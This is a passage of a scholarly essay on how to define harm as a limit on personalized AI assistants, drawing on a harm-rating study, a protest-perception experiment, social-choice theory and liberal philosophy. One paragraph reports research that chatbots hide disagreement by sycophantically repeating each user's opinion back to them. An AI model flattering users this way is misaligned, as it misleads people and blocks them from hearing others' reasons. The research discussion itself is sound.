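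They gave the model example scales to show what they wanted, including one about persuasive reviews. At the harmless end, a user wants help writing a fair review of a laptop. In the middle, the user is promoting a product and wants to play down its drawbacks. At the harmful end, the user wants five fake one-star reviews to damage a café down the street.

Li and colleagues then used an algorithm to choose 150 of the resulting 62,612 requests. They set it to cover many kinds of harm, and to take 64% of the 150 from the middle three of the 11 levels and 2% from the two extremes.

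Each rater imagined that the assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, then scored the request from 0 to 100. The scale had two fixed examples, a question about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders at 100. Raters relied on their own values for everything in between, and they produced 15,000 ratings in total.

People disagreed most about requests at levels 0.4 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is plainly harmful. One of the most disputed was a request for the objects that the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. Either a nurse or someone in danger of self-harm might want to know this.

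Li and colleagues also included six requests that they considered unambiguous, as a check. The three harmful ones, such as a question about which skyscrapers a car bomb could easily destroy, averaged 92. The three harmless ones, such as a question about tailoring a résumé to a job, averaged 7. Averages this close to the ends of the scale mean that most people gave extreme scores.

The raters agreed on the clear cases and disagreed about those in between, but the study's design exaggerates both the agreement and the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose the six check requests for their clarity and told everyone in advance what deserved a score of 100. They also deliberately filled the rest of the list with borderline cases. The results show where people disagree, but not how often they would disagree about the requests an assistant ordinarily receives.

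### What predicts a rating

Li and colleagues then estimated that features of the request, such as the kind of harm and the rights at stake, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Facts about the rater, including age, education, politics and answers to questionnaires on moral values and empathy, explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis also allowed for combinations of traits.

Requests scored higher if they involved danger to children, self-harm or crime, and lower if they involved psychological or social harm. The raters may still have taken psychological harm seriously, because the analysis only compares such requests with otherwise similar ones. But the pattern fits definitions that start from physical damage and basic needs, such as McLeod and colleagues', better than definitions that count distress.

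The 2% measures how well someone's background predicts their ratings, so it doesn't show that people nearly agree. Two people of the same age, party and schooling can still disagree sharply. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation in their data comes from differences between requests, which limits how much the raters' traits could explain. People who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Those who thought religion important reacted slightly more strongly to sexual content and social harm, but the effects were tiny.

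Even a statistical model built on the full text of the requests explained only 39% of the variation. The rest probably includes differences in values that the questionnaires missed, different ways of using the scale, and carelessness.

Another test suggests that much of the disagreement isn't due to carelessness. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If people differed only through random errors, their own ratings would be a worse guide than the group average, where those errors tend to cancel out. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since the model can predict high ratings for someone who rates everything high without knowing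 why they do.

Developers could use this result to build safety filters that match each user's own idea of harm. These filters might work well for outputs that affect only the user, but they wouldn't protect third parties, for the same reason that Ana can't decide alone whether her advertising harms the other café owner.

The study also measured something broader than harm to third parties. Self-harm was among the features that raised ratings most, although the person at risk is usually the user. Some raters may have disagreed about whether to count danger to the user at all, whereas Mill's principle excludes it. Raters also judged requests rather than outcomes. A filter also sees only the request, but someone rating a request for a mocking cartoon is not in the same position as a believer who has just seen one.

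Li and colleagues acknowledge that their raters all lived in the United States and worked in English. They mention two earlier datasets, DICES and PRISM, which had demographically varied raters but didn't include a systematic search for disputed cases. Some countries punish mockery of religion and others protect it, so a study of disputed cases across several countries would probably find more disagreement about Ana's cartoon than a study done only in the United States.

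### One video and two causes

People might disagree about fewer cases if a standard described harm in plain factual terms. The U.S. Supreme Court tried something similar in the Falwell case, when it replaced a test of whether speech was "outrageous" with one based on false statements. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people with different values agree on facts of this kind.

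In an experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, 200 American adults acted as jurors and watched a video of a political demonstration. In the case they judged, the protesters were suing the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the protesters said they had only chanted and argued their case peacefully.

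All the participants watched the same footage of a protest. Half believed the protesters were opponents of abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed they were students outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then excluded openly gay and lesbian people from the US armed forces. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the researchers cut the footage from 90 minutes of film shot when the Westboro Church, whose members preach against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew crowds of counter-demonstrators. They also checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

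Kahan and colleagues sorted the participants by cultural outlook. Roughly, hierarchical people accept differences of rank and traditional roles, and egalitarian people don't. Individualists think people should mostly look after themselves, and communitarians think society should look after its members. The table gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians.

| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
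|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Answers about whether the protesters had screamed in people's faces followed similar patterns. The percentages are rough because the 200 participants were split into eight groups of about 25. The hierarchical and egalitarian groups shifted in opposite directions when the location changed. People might reasonably interpret the same gestures differently in different places, since a patient outside a clinic may be easier to frighten than a student outside a recruitment office, but that would explain a shift in only one direction. Some participants may have seen what everybody else saw and answered out of loyalty to a cause, but a court that relied on their answers would have much the same problem.

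Kahan, Hoffman and Braman had found similar divisions over film of a police car chase. They thought the Supreme Court's decision in the case might be defensible, but not its insistence that the film allowed only one reasonable view of the facts.

Kahan and colleagues call this tendency "cognitive illiberalism". In an excerpt from the protest article, published in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update*, they explain that people who sincerely want to be neutral unconsciously fit their perceptions of risk to their own idea of a good life. A liberal state tries to justify its laws by interests that all citizens share, such as physical security and public health. But if officials tend to see threats to security in the conduct of people they disapprove of, they will favour one way of life while believing they are neutral. Kahan described this condition in a 2007 article, *The Cognitively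 Illiberal State*.

The Supreme Court overturned a $5 million award to the parents of a soldier whose funeral the church in the video had picketed, because the parents' distress was a reaction to the church's message. Kahan points out that if a state instead banned intimidating mourners, jurors who hated the message might sincerely believe they saw intimidation.

According to the excerpt, the liberal harm criterion may not avoid the problem. A harm limit that forbade intimidating messages would face this problem in the case of the neighbour of Ana's who has been anxious since a burglary. People who want the street closed may see Ana's message about thefts as useful information, while those who want it open may see it as a threat. Keeping values out of the discussion does not help much either. According to another excerpt published by the Cultural Cognition Project, citizens readily take even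 purely practical justifications as support for somebody's worldview, and people should be open about their partiality.

Legal training may reduce this disagreement. In a follow-up, *Ideology or Situation Sense*, participants had to decide whether a police officer broke a law by warning a family counselling centre that a job applicant was secretly an activist for the other side of the abortion debate. When the centre opposed abortion, 86% of egalitarian individualist students thought the officer had broken the law, against 63% of hierarchical communitarian students. When the centre supported abortion rights, 78% of the hierarchical communitarians thought so. Lawyers, by contrast, overwhelmingly agreed in both versions that the law did not require proof that the officer knew the conduct was illegal.

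The lawyers were doing their usual work of interpreting a statute, not deciding what a film showed. Even so, the result suggests that trained reviewers with different politics could apply a written definition of harm consistently, though someone would first have to write it.

### When both sides argue from harm

If values shape what people see as harm, both sides of a dispute can sincerely base their arguments on harm. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, the legal scholar Harcourt (1999) describes how this happened in American politics.

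In the 1960s, conservatives such as Devlin argued from morality, while liberals such as Hart argued from harm. But Devlin blurred this distinction by also arguing that immorality injures society, and conservatives increasingly relied on that part of his argument.

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges under a law from the end of Prohibition. Mayor Richard Daley said that people were voting for home values, children and the elderly, and denied that anyone was trying to bring Prohibition back. In New York, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani justified strict policing of begging, graffiti and public drinking by arguing that disorder leads to murder and robbery. When New York and San Francisco moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s, the argument was about AIDS, not the morality of homosexuality.

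People on the other side argued from harm too. Supporters of legal marijuana once called its use a victimless crime, but later stressed the damage done by the war on drugs and campaigned for "harm reduction". In the dispute over pornography, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon proposed regulating it because, she argued, it leads to violence against women. Frank Easterbrook, the judge who struck down an Indianapolis ordinance based on her proposal, accepted that pornography harms women but thought the harm simply showed its power as speech, which the Constitution protects.

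Harcourt argues that the harm principle used to work as a threshold: if conduct harmed nobody, liberals could reject a ban on it. Now that people can plausibly argue that almost any disputed conduct does harm, nearly every proposed ban meets that threshold. People then argue about which harms are worse, and the principle gives no guidance on that. Harcourt calls the result a "harm free-for-all", and cites Feinberg's admission that legislators have to compare conflicting interests using their fallible judgment.

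Smith thought the harm principle had always been empty, whereas Harcourt thinks it placed real limits on regulation until its opponents adopted it. Even as Mill used it, though, the principle allowed a good deal of regulation. Harcourt notes that Mill used it to justify taxing alcohol and banning public drunkenness.

Harcourt's evidence concerns what people argue in public, and he doesn't claim that these arguments caused the laws. Some speakers may have cared mainly about sin and found that harm persuaded more voters. It is easier to allege harm than to prove it. Evidence that closing bars doesn't reduce crime or raise house prices would refute Daley's argument, but it couldn't refute someone who simply thinks drinking is sinful. Harcourt suspects that the change may be for the better, because people who have to identify the harms may make better-informed decisions and choose more suitable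 remedies. Kahan's experiments suggest that progress will be slow, since people with different outlooks may see different things in the same evidence.

Even with perfect evidence about Chicago's bars, people would still have to weigh quieter streets against having somewhere to drink and an owner's livelihood. The neighbourhoods settled this by voting. A court settled the dispute in Indianapolis, so arguing from harm doesn't commit people to aggregating individual judgments.

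### Violence, theft and fraud

The people in these disputes already agreed about a good deal. Giuliani didn't have to persuade anyone that murder and robbery are harmful, only that graffiti leads to them, and MacKinnon could rely on a shared horror of rape. The participants in the protest experiment applied the same rule against threatening and obstructing people, but disagreed about whether the protesters had broken it.

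The sixth premise therefore needs a qualification. People with different values would probably choose standards that agree about clear cases of violence, theft and fraud but differ about much else. This partial agreement fits Hart's view of the rules that no society can do without, and resembles what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons.

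Some of the agreement is only verbal, since people can condemn murder and theft without agreeing on which acts those words cover. The check requests in *PluriHarms* are better evidence of agreement because they describe what the user wants in neutral terms. A request for a list of buildings to bomb scored near the top for harm among raters whose politics, religion and education varied widely.

People agree less as the cases become less clear. People who all condemn violence disagreed about whether a crowd on a video was threatening anyone. People also disagree about borderline cases of theft, as the Associated Press case showed, and of fraud. Inventing five customers to ruin a café is clearly fraudulent, but playing down a product's drawbacks seems like ordinary selling to some people and dishonest to others.

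Neither *PluriHarms* nor the protest experiment measures what share of ordinary requests falls inside the shared core. Of the things Ana might ask for, fake reviews and the invented story about rats surely fall inside it, while her cartoon, her letter to her brother and her honest campaign messages don't.

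## What a harm limit on personalized AI leaves for collective decision

For requests outside this shared core, somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. If that means combining everyone's judgments about harm, the harm limit brings back the aggregation that personalization was meant to avoid.

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) presents personalization as a remedy for the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few annotators shape a model that millions of people use. In one project, five contractors had supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers had supplied 80%. But the paper also says that personalization needs limits, and that setting them is "inherently a normative decision". It suggests that a company might let users have a rude or sarcastic model but not a racist one, and might let models take different political positions as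 long as none is fascist.

They divided the decisions into three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Outputs that are very likely illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | The law, which the company providing the model must build in |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | Anything else a company wants to forbid or require, such as giving several views on legalising cannabis | The company providing the model, or one that builds an application on it |
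| Three: tailored requirements | What the user wants from the model | The user, within the limits of the other two tiers |

Ana's cartoon falls into Tier One in countries that punish mockery of religion. Elsewhere, a company may either forbid the cartoon, the letter and the campaign messages or let her decide. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the company. They compare the problem to early drafts of Britain's Online Safety Bill, which treated legal but harmful content separately from illegal content.

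The people affected by an output do not make the decision in any of the tiers. The believers can influence Tier One if they vote in the country whose law applies, and Tier Two if the company worries about losing them as customers. So the harm limit brings back a decision that binds everybody, but a company can make it without aggregating anyone's views.

### Who sets a limit, and whom it suppresses

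A harm limit can also rest on a collection of opinions that nobody deliberately chose as its basis. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment research, counted 32 papers that treat alignment as keeping to safety constraints. The standards in these papers often come from existing datasets, and researchers have not systematically checked whether they suit other populations. The limit may then reflect the pooled opinions of whichever annotators an earlier project recruited.

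*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on how models can reflect people's differing views. Wu and Bodhwani note that any safety boundary removes some of those views and stops some users from steering the model where they want. Researchers should therefore report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

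*PLURAL* (2026) reports that training on its data brought models closer to the values of particular countries. It notes that matching some countries' views on gender equality may require a model to endorse unequal rights to work for men and women, which current safety norms discourage. The harm limit therefore restricts personalization more for users in those countries.

That doesn't show that the limit is wrong. Women who lose the chance to work are third parties too, and a harm limit that never suppressed a popular view would not protect them. Wu and Bodhwani's questions are useful because they make the choice explicit. They also separate what people believe from how a system should act on those beliefs, and a survey of opinions about women's work can measure only the beliefs.

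### A fixed floor

Some researchers don't want the most important limits put to a vote. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not align AI to aggregated preferences. They propose a floor that no user or culture can override. A system should try to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it may adapt to different views on questions such as how to weigh individual independence against reliance on family.

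They defend the floor by pointing to standards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Accuracy can be checked against facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimate of the truth, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. They write that values such as gender roles "must be aggregated" because those values have no such benchmark. They accept that their choice of benchmarks reflects a particular tradition.

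The floor handles some of Ana's requests well. An assistant that followed it would draft a persuasive advertisement but refuse to invent a testimonial or a story about rats, and nobody would have to vote on whether the other café owner suffered harm. But the floor also allows the cartoon, the letter and the honest campaign messages, whatever their effects on other people.

Kazeev and Phan keep safety boundaries against "lawful-but-harmful" outputs in addition to the floor, but they don't explain how to draw them. One of their examples is corporal punishment in the home, which is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and which roughly 30% of adults worldwide think necessary for raising a child properly. A parent in one of those jurisdictions could ask for advice on it that was honest, accurate and lawful. A developer who wanted the assistant to refuse would need a judgment about harm to the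 child, who is a third party. Medical evidence would support that judgment, but some parents will accept the evidence and still think discipline matters more.

### Maximizing welfare with a bound on harm

Other researchers aggregate everything and add protection against harm. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate each person's preferences from their choices between pairs of options. They then look for the single model that maximizes total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a floor.

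Their measure of welfare compares the model with a coin toss. If a person prefers one answer to another with strength *s*, and the model gives the preferred answer a fraction *q* of the time, the person's welfare is *s* × (*q* − ½). Suppose Jo and Kim prefer answer X to answer Y with strength 4, while Lee prefers Y with strength 6.

| What the model does | Jo | Kim | Lee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
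| Always gives X | +2 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Gives X three times in four | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a floor, the model always gives X. A floor of −1.5 for each person allows X three times in four. With a floor of zero, the model has to toss a coin, because anything better for Jo and Kim is worse for Lee. On a single disputed question, a floor of zero therefore lets each person veto anything other than a coin toss.

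The floor is much weaker when it applies to many questions together. Suppose half of all requests concern something other than X, on which Lee's preference has strength 10 and Jo's and Kim's opposing preferences each have strength 1. If the model always sides with Lee on those requests, Lee gains 5 on them and loses 3 on requests about X, for an average of +1. Jo and Kim each average +0.75. Nobody falls below zero, although Lee loses every time X comes up.

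Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Maximizing total welfare and standard training each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but it lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A small number of people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for the loss.

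This shows that a bound on individual losses can work in practice, but the losses are not harms in the sense the harm limit needs. A believer who hated the cartoon would count as unharmed if the model pleased them often enough on other subjects. A spiteful neighbour would also count as harmed whenever the model frustrated their spite, the kind of preference Harsanyi tried to exclude. A coin toss is a strange baseline when one of the two answers is dangerous, or when both insult the same people.

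Someone also has to set the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several, including zero, a maximum share of what each person could have gained, and the highest level that everyone can reach at once. They acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but add that standard training already involves similar choices, made out of sight through who gets to label the data. They leave open who should choose, calling it "a governance question that we do not address".

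### A ranking or a list of answers

A harm limit on personalized AI leaves a group much less to decide than Wojtowicz and colleagues' single model does. If everybody shares one model, the group needs a way to rank its possible answers. Ten answers can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and Arrow's theorem applies once there are at least three. If each user has their own model, the group only has to decide which kinds of effect on other people count as harm, not whether a conservative chatbot is better than a socialist one. Ten kinds of effect require ten yes-or-no decisions, which allow 1,024 possible standards.

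Many of these questions can be answered without a vote. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that people may all prefer A to both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. They propose that AI systems should follow society's preferences where these are clear, and see rights as one common way of recording those preferences. The law also leaves room for freedom. A company's system can be aligned with society even though it takes customers from a competitor, because social norms allow competition within the rules.

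Ana's honest advertisements pass this test, and the fake reviews fail it. The cartoon is harder, because Korinek and Balwit accept that society's preferences offer no guidance where society really disagrees. They also think that larger groups generally agree on less, which is a problem for a company with users in every country. They suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead of unanimity. That settles more cases, but somebody has to decide how small a minority must be before the rest may override it.

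For the remaining cases, a yes-or-no question has a great advantage. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are only two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a result, though the result may be a tie.
- Every voter has the same weight.
- It treats the two options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
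- If the vote is tied and one person changes their mind in favour of an option, that option wins.

Majority votes can't cycle when there are only two options, so a group that votes on whether an insult to religion is harm avoids Arrow's problem.

May's third condition, that the rule treat the options alike, is open to question here because it requires no stronger case to call something harm than to permit it. Many liberals would put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. Suppose 260 of 500 people vote to count insults to religion as harm. Majority rule would count them as harm, but a two-thirds rule would require 334 votes and leave them permitted. People who give freedom different weight will disagree about the threshold.

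Yes-or-no votes also ignore how strongly people feel. The raters in *PluriHarms* scored requests from 0 to 100, which captures strength of feeling but invites exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to rate it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but reporting 0 pulls it down to 4, closer to this person's own view. The median, the middle score, stays at 6 either way. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting if the system settles each choice between two options by a vote that counts only which side people favour.

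The wording of the question can also affect the outcome. Ana's cartoon both insults believers and satirises an idea. A majority might vote that insulting people for their faith is harm, and a different majority might vote that satirising ideas is not. Whoever draws up the list of effects therefore has a good deal of influence over the result.

### When the answers conflict

Separate votes can contradict each other. Suppose everyone accepts Feinberg's definition, on which an effect is harm if it sets back someone's interests and is wrongful. Three raters consider Ana's plan to sell coffee below cost for a month.

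| | Is it a setback for the other owner? | Is it wrongful? | Is it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Rater B thinks the owner will lose money, but through fair competition. Rater C thinks undercutting a neighbour like this is shabby, but that one slow month won't hurt an established café. Each rater is consistent, yet majorities hold that the plan is a setback, that it is wrongful, and that it is not harm, a combination their shared definition rules out.

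This can happen in large groups with clear majorities. If 40% of people answer yes to both parts, 30% see only a setback and 30% see only a wrong, then 70% affirm each part but only 40% call the plan harm. The conflict becomes impossible once more than 75% affirm each part. Fewer than 25% then reject each part, so fewer than half reject at least one and more than half accept both.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. When propositions are connected as they are here, no rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent judgments people may hold, counts everybody equally, and settles every proposition in the same way, looking only at what people think about that proposition.

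A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the parts and deducing the answer, which makes Ana's plan count as harm, or by voting only on the conclusion, which does not. Voting on the parts gives the group reasons it can apply to other cases, but may lead to a conclusion that most members reject. It also gives Rater B an incentive to lie, because B can change the first result by denying that the owner suffers a setback, and so get the verdict B believes is right.

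Developers face this choice when they train models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that using a written list of principles means combining people's judgments about principles instead of their preferences, which makes consistency a central concern. A company that asks the three raters only whether Ana's plan is harmful will train its model to help her, but if it asks them which principles apply and has the model deduce the answer, the model will refuse. A company that used both methods could give the same model conflicting training.

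### Asking the public

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that hard constraints such as safety, law and privacy should come first. Where legitimate disagreement remains, a system might present several positions, personalize its answer, or leave the matter to a participatory decision. Presenting several positions or personalizing the answer works well if a user asks whether God exists, but neither settles whether Ana's cartoon should go online. For effects on third parties, the remaining options are a participatory decision or a decision by somebody else.

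Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original list as ad hoc, since developers had chosen it for research purposes. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles. The participants chose rules without knowing how these might affect them personally.

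In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. It reported that the respondents largely agreed with the document, and it changed some rules where they did not. The company itself made the final decision about which disagreements should lead to a change.

These exercises give people outside the companies a voice, but general principles can attract wide support without settling much. Almost anyone, including Ana and all the people she upsets, would vote for the principle that an assistant should not harm others. The model then has to interpret the principle, both when it criticises its own answers and when it judges which of two answers is better. *Statutory Construction* compares this to the work of a judge, and warns that different interpretations lead to inconsistent judgments in current models.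 Asking the public about particular cases would leave less to interpretation, but would take far more questions, many of them connected.

AI might help people answer more of the questions a harm limit leaves for collective decision. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested a process in which several AI agents represented different human perspectives in making policy. The 746 people who took part in a simplified version preferred it to a process with a single AI. That is encouraging, but people can like a process that represents them badly. The study recommends using such agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

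Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, goes further and has models vote. Each juror is a small model of one person's preferences, and the jury chooses among an AI system's possible answers. Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from three centuries, with traditionalists making up three-quarters of the sixteenth-century group and progressives 70% of the modern one. Both the jury's make-up and the voting rule could substantially change the result. Freedman sees this as a reason to make the voting explicit, because people can then inspect the jury and argue about it, whereas ordinary training hides the same choices inside one model. For a jury on Ana's cartoon, people would have to decide how many seats the believers should have.

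### Drawing the line without a vote

AI companies set most harm limits today without asking everyone affected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts. Anthropic's recent version contrasts rules, which are predictable but can't anticipate every situation, with judgment, which adapts to new ones. A company that relies on rules decides in advance whether mocking a religion is harm, while one that relies on judgment leaves each case to the model, guided by the character it acquired in training. Either way, the company's staff act on their own view of what people owe each other, however widely they consult.

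Korinek and Balwit warn that someone who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes becomes a dictator whenever they misread those wishes, or the wishes change, unless a democratic process can correct them. Kazeev and Phan stress the opposite danger, that a legitimate process can still produce a bad rule, since majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. A company's staff may protect a small religious group better than a vote would. But if the staff get it wrong, the group can only complain or switch to another company's AI, and switching doesn't help people affected by other users' outputs.

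A legislature aggregates by voting, but it combines the judgments of a few hundred members who have debated a text, not the preferences of everyone the text affects. Courts then apply the text to particular cases. A legislature can also keep some questions from being decided by majorities at all, by giving people rights that ordinary laws can't remove. Gabriel and colleagues ask who decides, and the answer here is that voters, legislators and judges each decide a part.

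Whoever draws the line can at least make the decision easy to challenge. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends recording, for each exclusion, the excluded claim, the reason, and who had the authority to decide. It also recommends preserving dissent where that is safe and providing a route of appeal. If an assistant refused to draw the cartoon, Ana could then find out why and contest the rule. The believers would need the same route if the assistant drew it, because the company would have excluded their claim that the cartoon harms them.

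## Liberal replies: public justification, separate communities and bargaining

A company that hears appeals from Ana and the believers has to give the losing side a reason for its decision. Many liberal philosophers think such reasons matter more than votes. They agree that people need a common standard, but think it can bind people who would not have chosen it, as long as it rests on reasons those people could accept. They call this requirement public justification. Other liberals would have the common standard cover less, by letting people live under different rules or buy and sell exceptions.

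### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls gave the best-known account of public justification in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought honest and intelligent people in a free society will always disagree about God and the good life, because the evidence is hard to weigh and their experiences differ. He concluded that the basic laws can't rest on any one of these views, but can rest on an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same laws for different reasons. A Protestant may support freedom of worship because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because nobody should have to pretend to believe. Rawls distinguished this from a truce between groups too weak to defeat each other, which ends when one of them grows stronger.

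An overlapping consensus about harm would need a list of things that people can't afford to lose, whatever their values. Rawls had a list of this kind, although he used it to compare people's shares rather than to define harm. His primary goods are things citizens need for almost any plan of life:

- basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
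- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of public life that let people see themselves as equal members of society

A definition based on this list might count an effect as harm if it deprives someone of primary goods that fair rules entitle them to. Ana's letter takes none of these goods from her brother. Her honest advertisements reduce the other owner's income, but fair rules allow customers to change cafés. The invented story about rats reduces that income unfairly. We can reach these answers without counting preferences.

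The cartoon is harder because of the last item. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron drew on Rawls to argue that posters and leaflets that deny a group's equal standing do real harm and that the law may forbid them, though he thought it should allow attacks on a group's beliefs. Many other liberals oppose such laws because free expression is also on the list. People can accept all five items and still disagree about a cartoon that draws the believers as vermin.

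### Fair principles for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies this approach to AI. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He thinks designers should instead look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection.

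Liberals could start from what people already accept. Gabriel thinks human rights are promising because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain arguments for them. But the rights with the widest support are negative ones, such as protection from violence, and these give no guidance on many ordinary requests. He also cites a comparison of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), but differed substantially in how they interpreted the principles and whom they applied them to. Companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa or from South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

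Some of this agreement may be only verbal, and chatbots can make that harder to notice. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that chatbots hide disagreement by going along with whoever is talking to them. If Ana and a believer each asked their own assistant whether the cartoon was harmful, each might hear their own opinion repeated. Neither would then learn the other's reasons, which would make it harder to find reasons that both could accept.

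Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want safe AI and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can evaluate principles more easily than a large dataset of particular choices.

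Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would insist on equal freedom of conscience, because they wouldn't gamble on belonging to the dominant religion. That protects both Ana's opinions and the believers' worship, but it doesn't settle how much mockery believers must tolerate, because people behind the veil don't know whether they would mind humiliation or censorship more.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) presents an argument he developed with the Google researcher Geoff Keeling against the common view that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". He thinks this formula gives too little guidance and ignores the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect. As in the earlier study of AI assistants, he proposes choosing the principles through a fair process. This approach suits the harm limit well, because an assistant built around its user is most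 likely to overlook third parties.

A company has to find out which reasons third parties could accept. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a rule by reasoning on one's own and justifying it to the people affected, who can answer back. One recent proposal would have AI systems anticipate those people's counterarguments. But language models still simulate such deliberation poorly on contested ethical questions, and Habermas wanted the people affected to take part themselves.

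Developers can also ask people for their reasons. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) derived a list of principles for AI partly from people's explanations of why they preferred one answer to another. In one example, a user writes a sentence containing nonsense words, and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A developer who saw only the choice might infer that the annotator likes detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply seemed dismissive. Survey participants preferred the resulting principles to a list inferred from choices alone.

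Reasons are closer to public justification than bare preferences are. However, Bell and colleagues then grouped similar principles, scored them and kept the top ones. They scored people's general statements about AI by how central each was among all the statements, as a rough substitute for consensus. This method still aggregates, because a reason that few people gave but everybody could accept might lose to a common one.

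### Disagreement about justice

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron objected that people disagree about justice as sincerely and deeply as they do about religion, and for the same reasons. Reasonable people differ about abortion or taxation because the evidence is hard to assess and their experiences differ. If reasonable disagreement means that laws can't rest on a religious doctrine, it seems to mean that they can't rest on a theory of justice either, including any theory that might define harm.

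Current training methods face a similar objection. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, learning from human feedback and giving a model a written constitution. They concluded that none of the three gives a model's answers political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary by their research group, MINT.

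The philosopher Jonathan Quong answered Waldron in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He argued that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share some premises, such as that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. They disagree about what follows from those premises. The losing side can therefore recognise the winners' reasons as the right kind of reason, even if it thinks they are mistaken. People who disagree about whether God exists may share no such premises.

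Quong's distinction helps sort the objections to Ana's requests. When the café owner says that selling coffee below cost is unfair to small traders, he gives a reason she can recognise. When a believer says that God forbids the cartoon, Ana can't accept the premise. But she can recognise the believer's reason if it is that the cartoon signals to the congregation that it isn't welcome in the town. On Quong's view, only shareable reasons like these could justify a rule against the cartoon. Believers would soon learn to use them, much as the American campaigners Harcourt describes learned to argue from harm.

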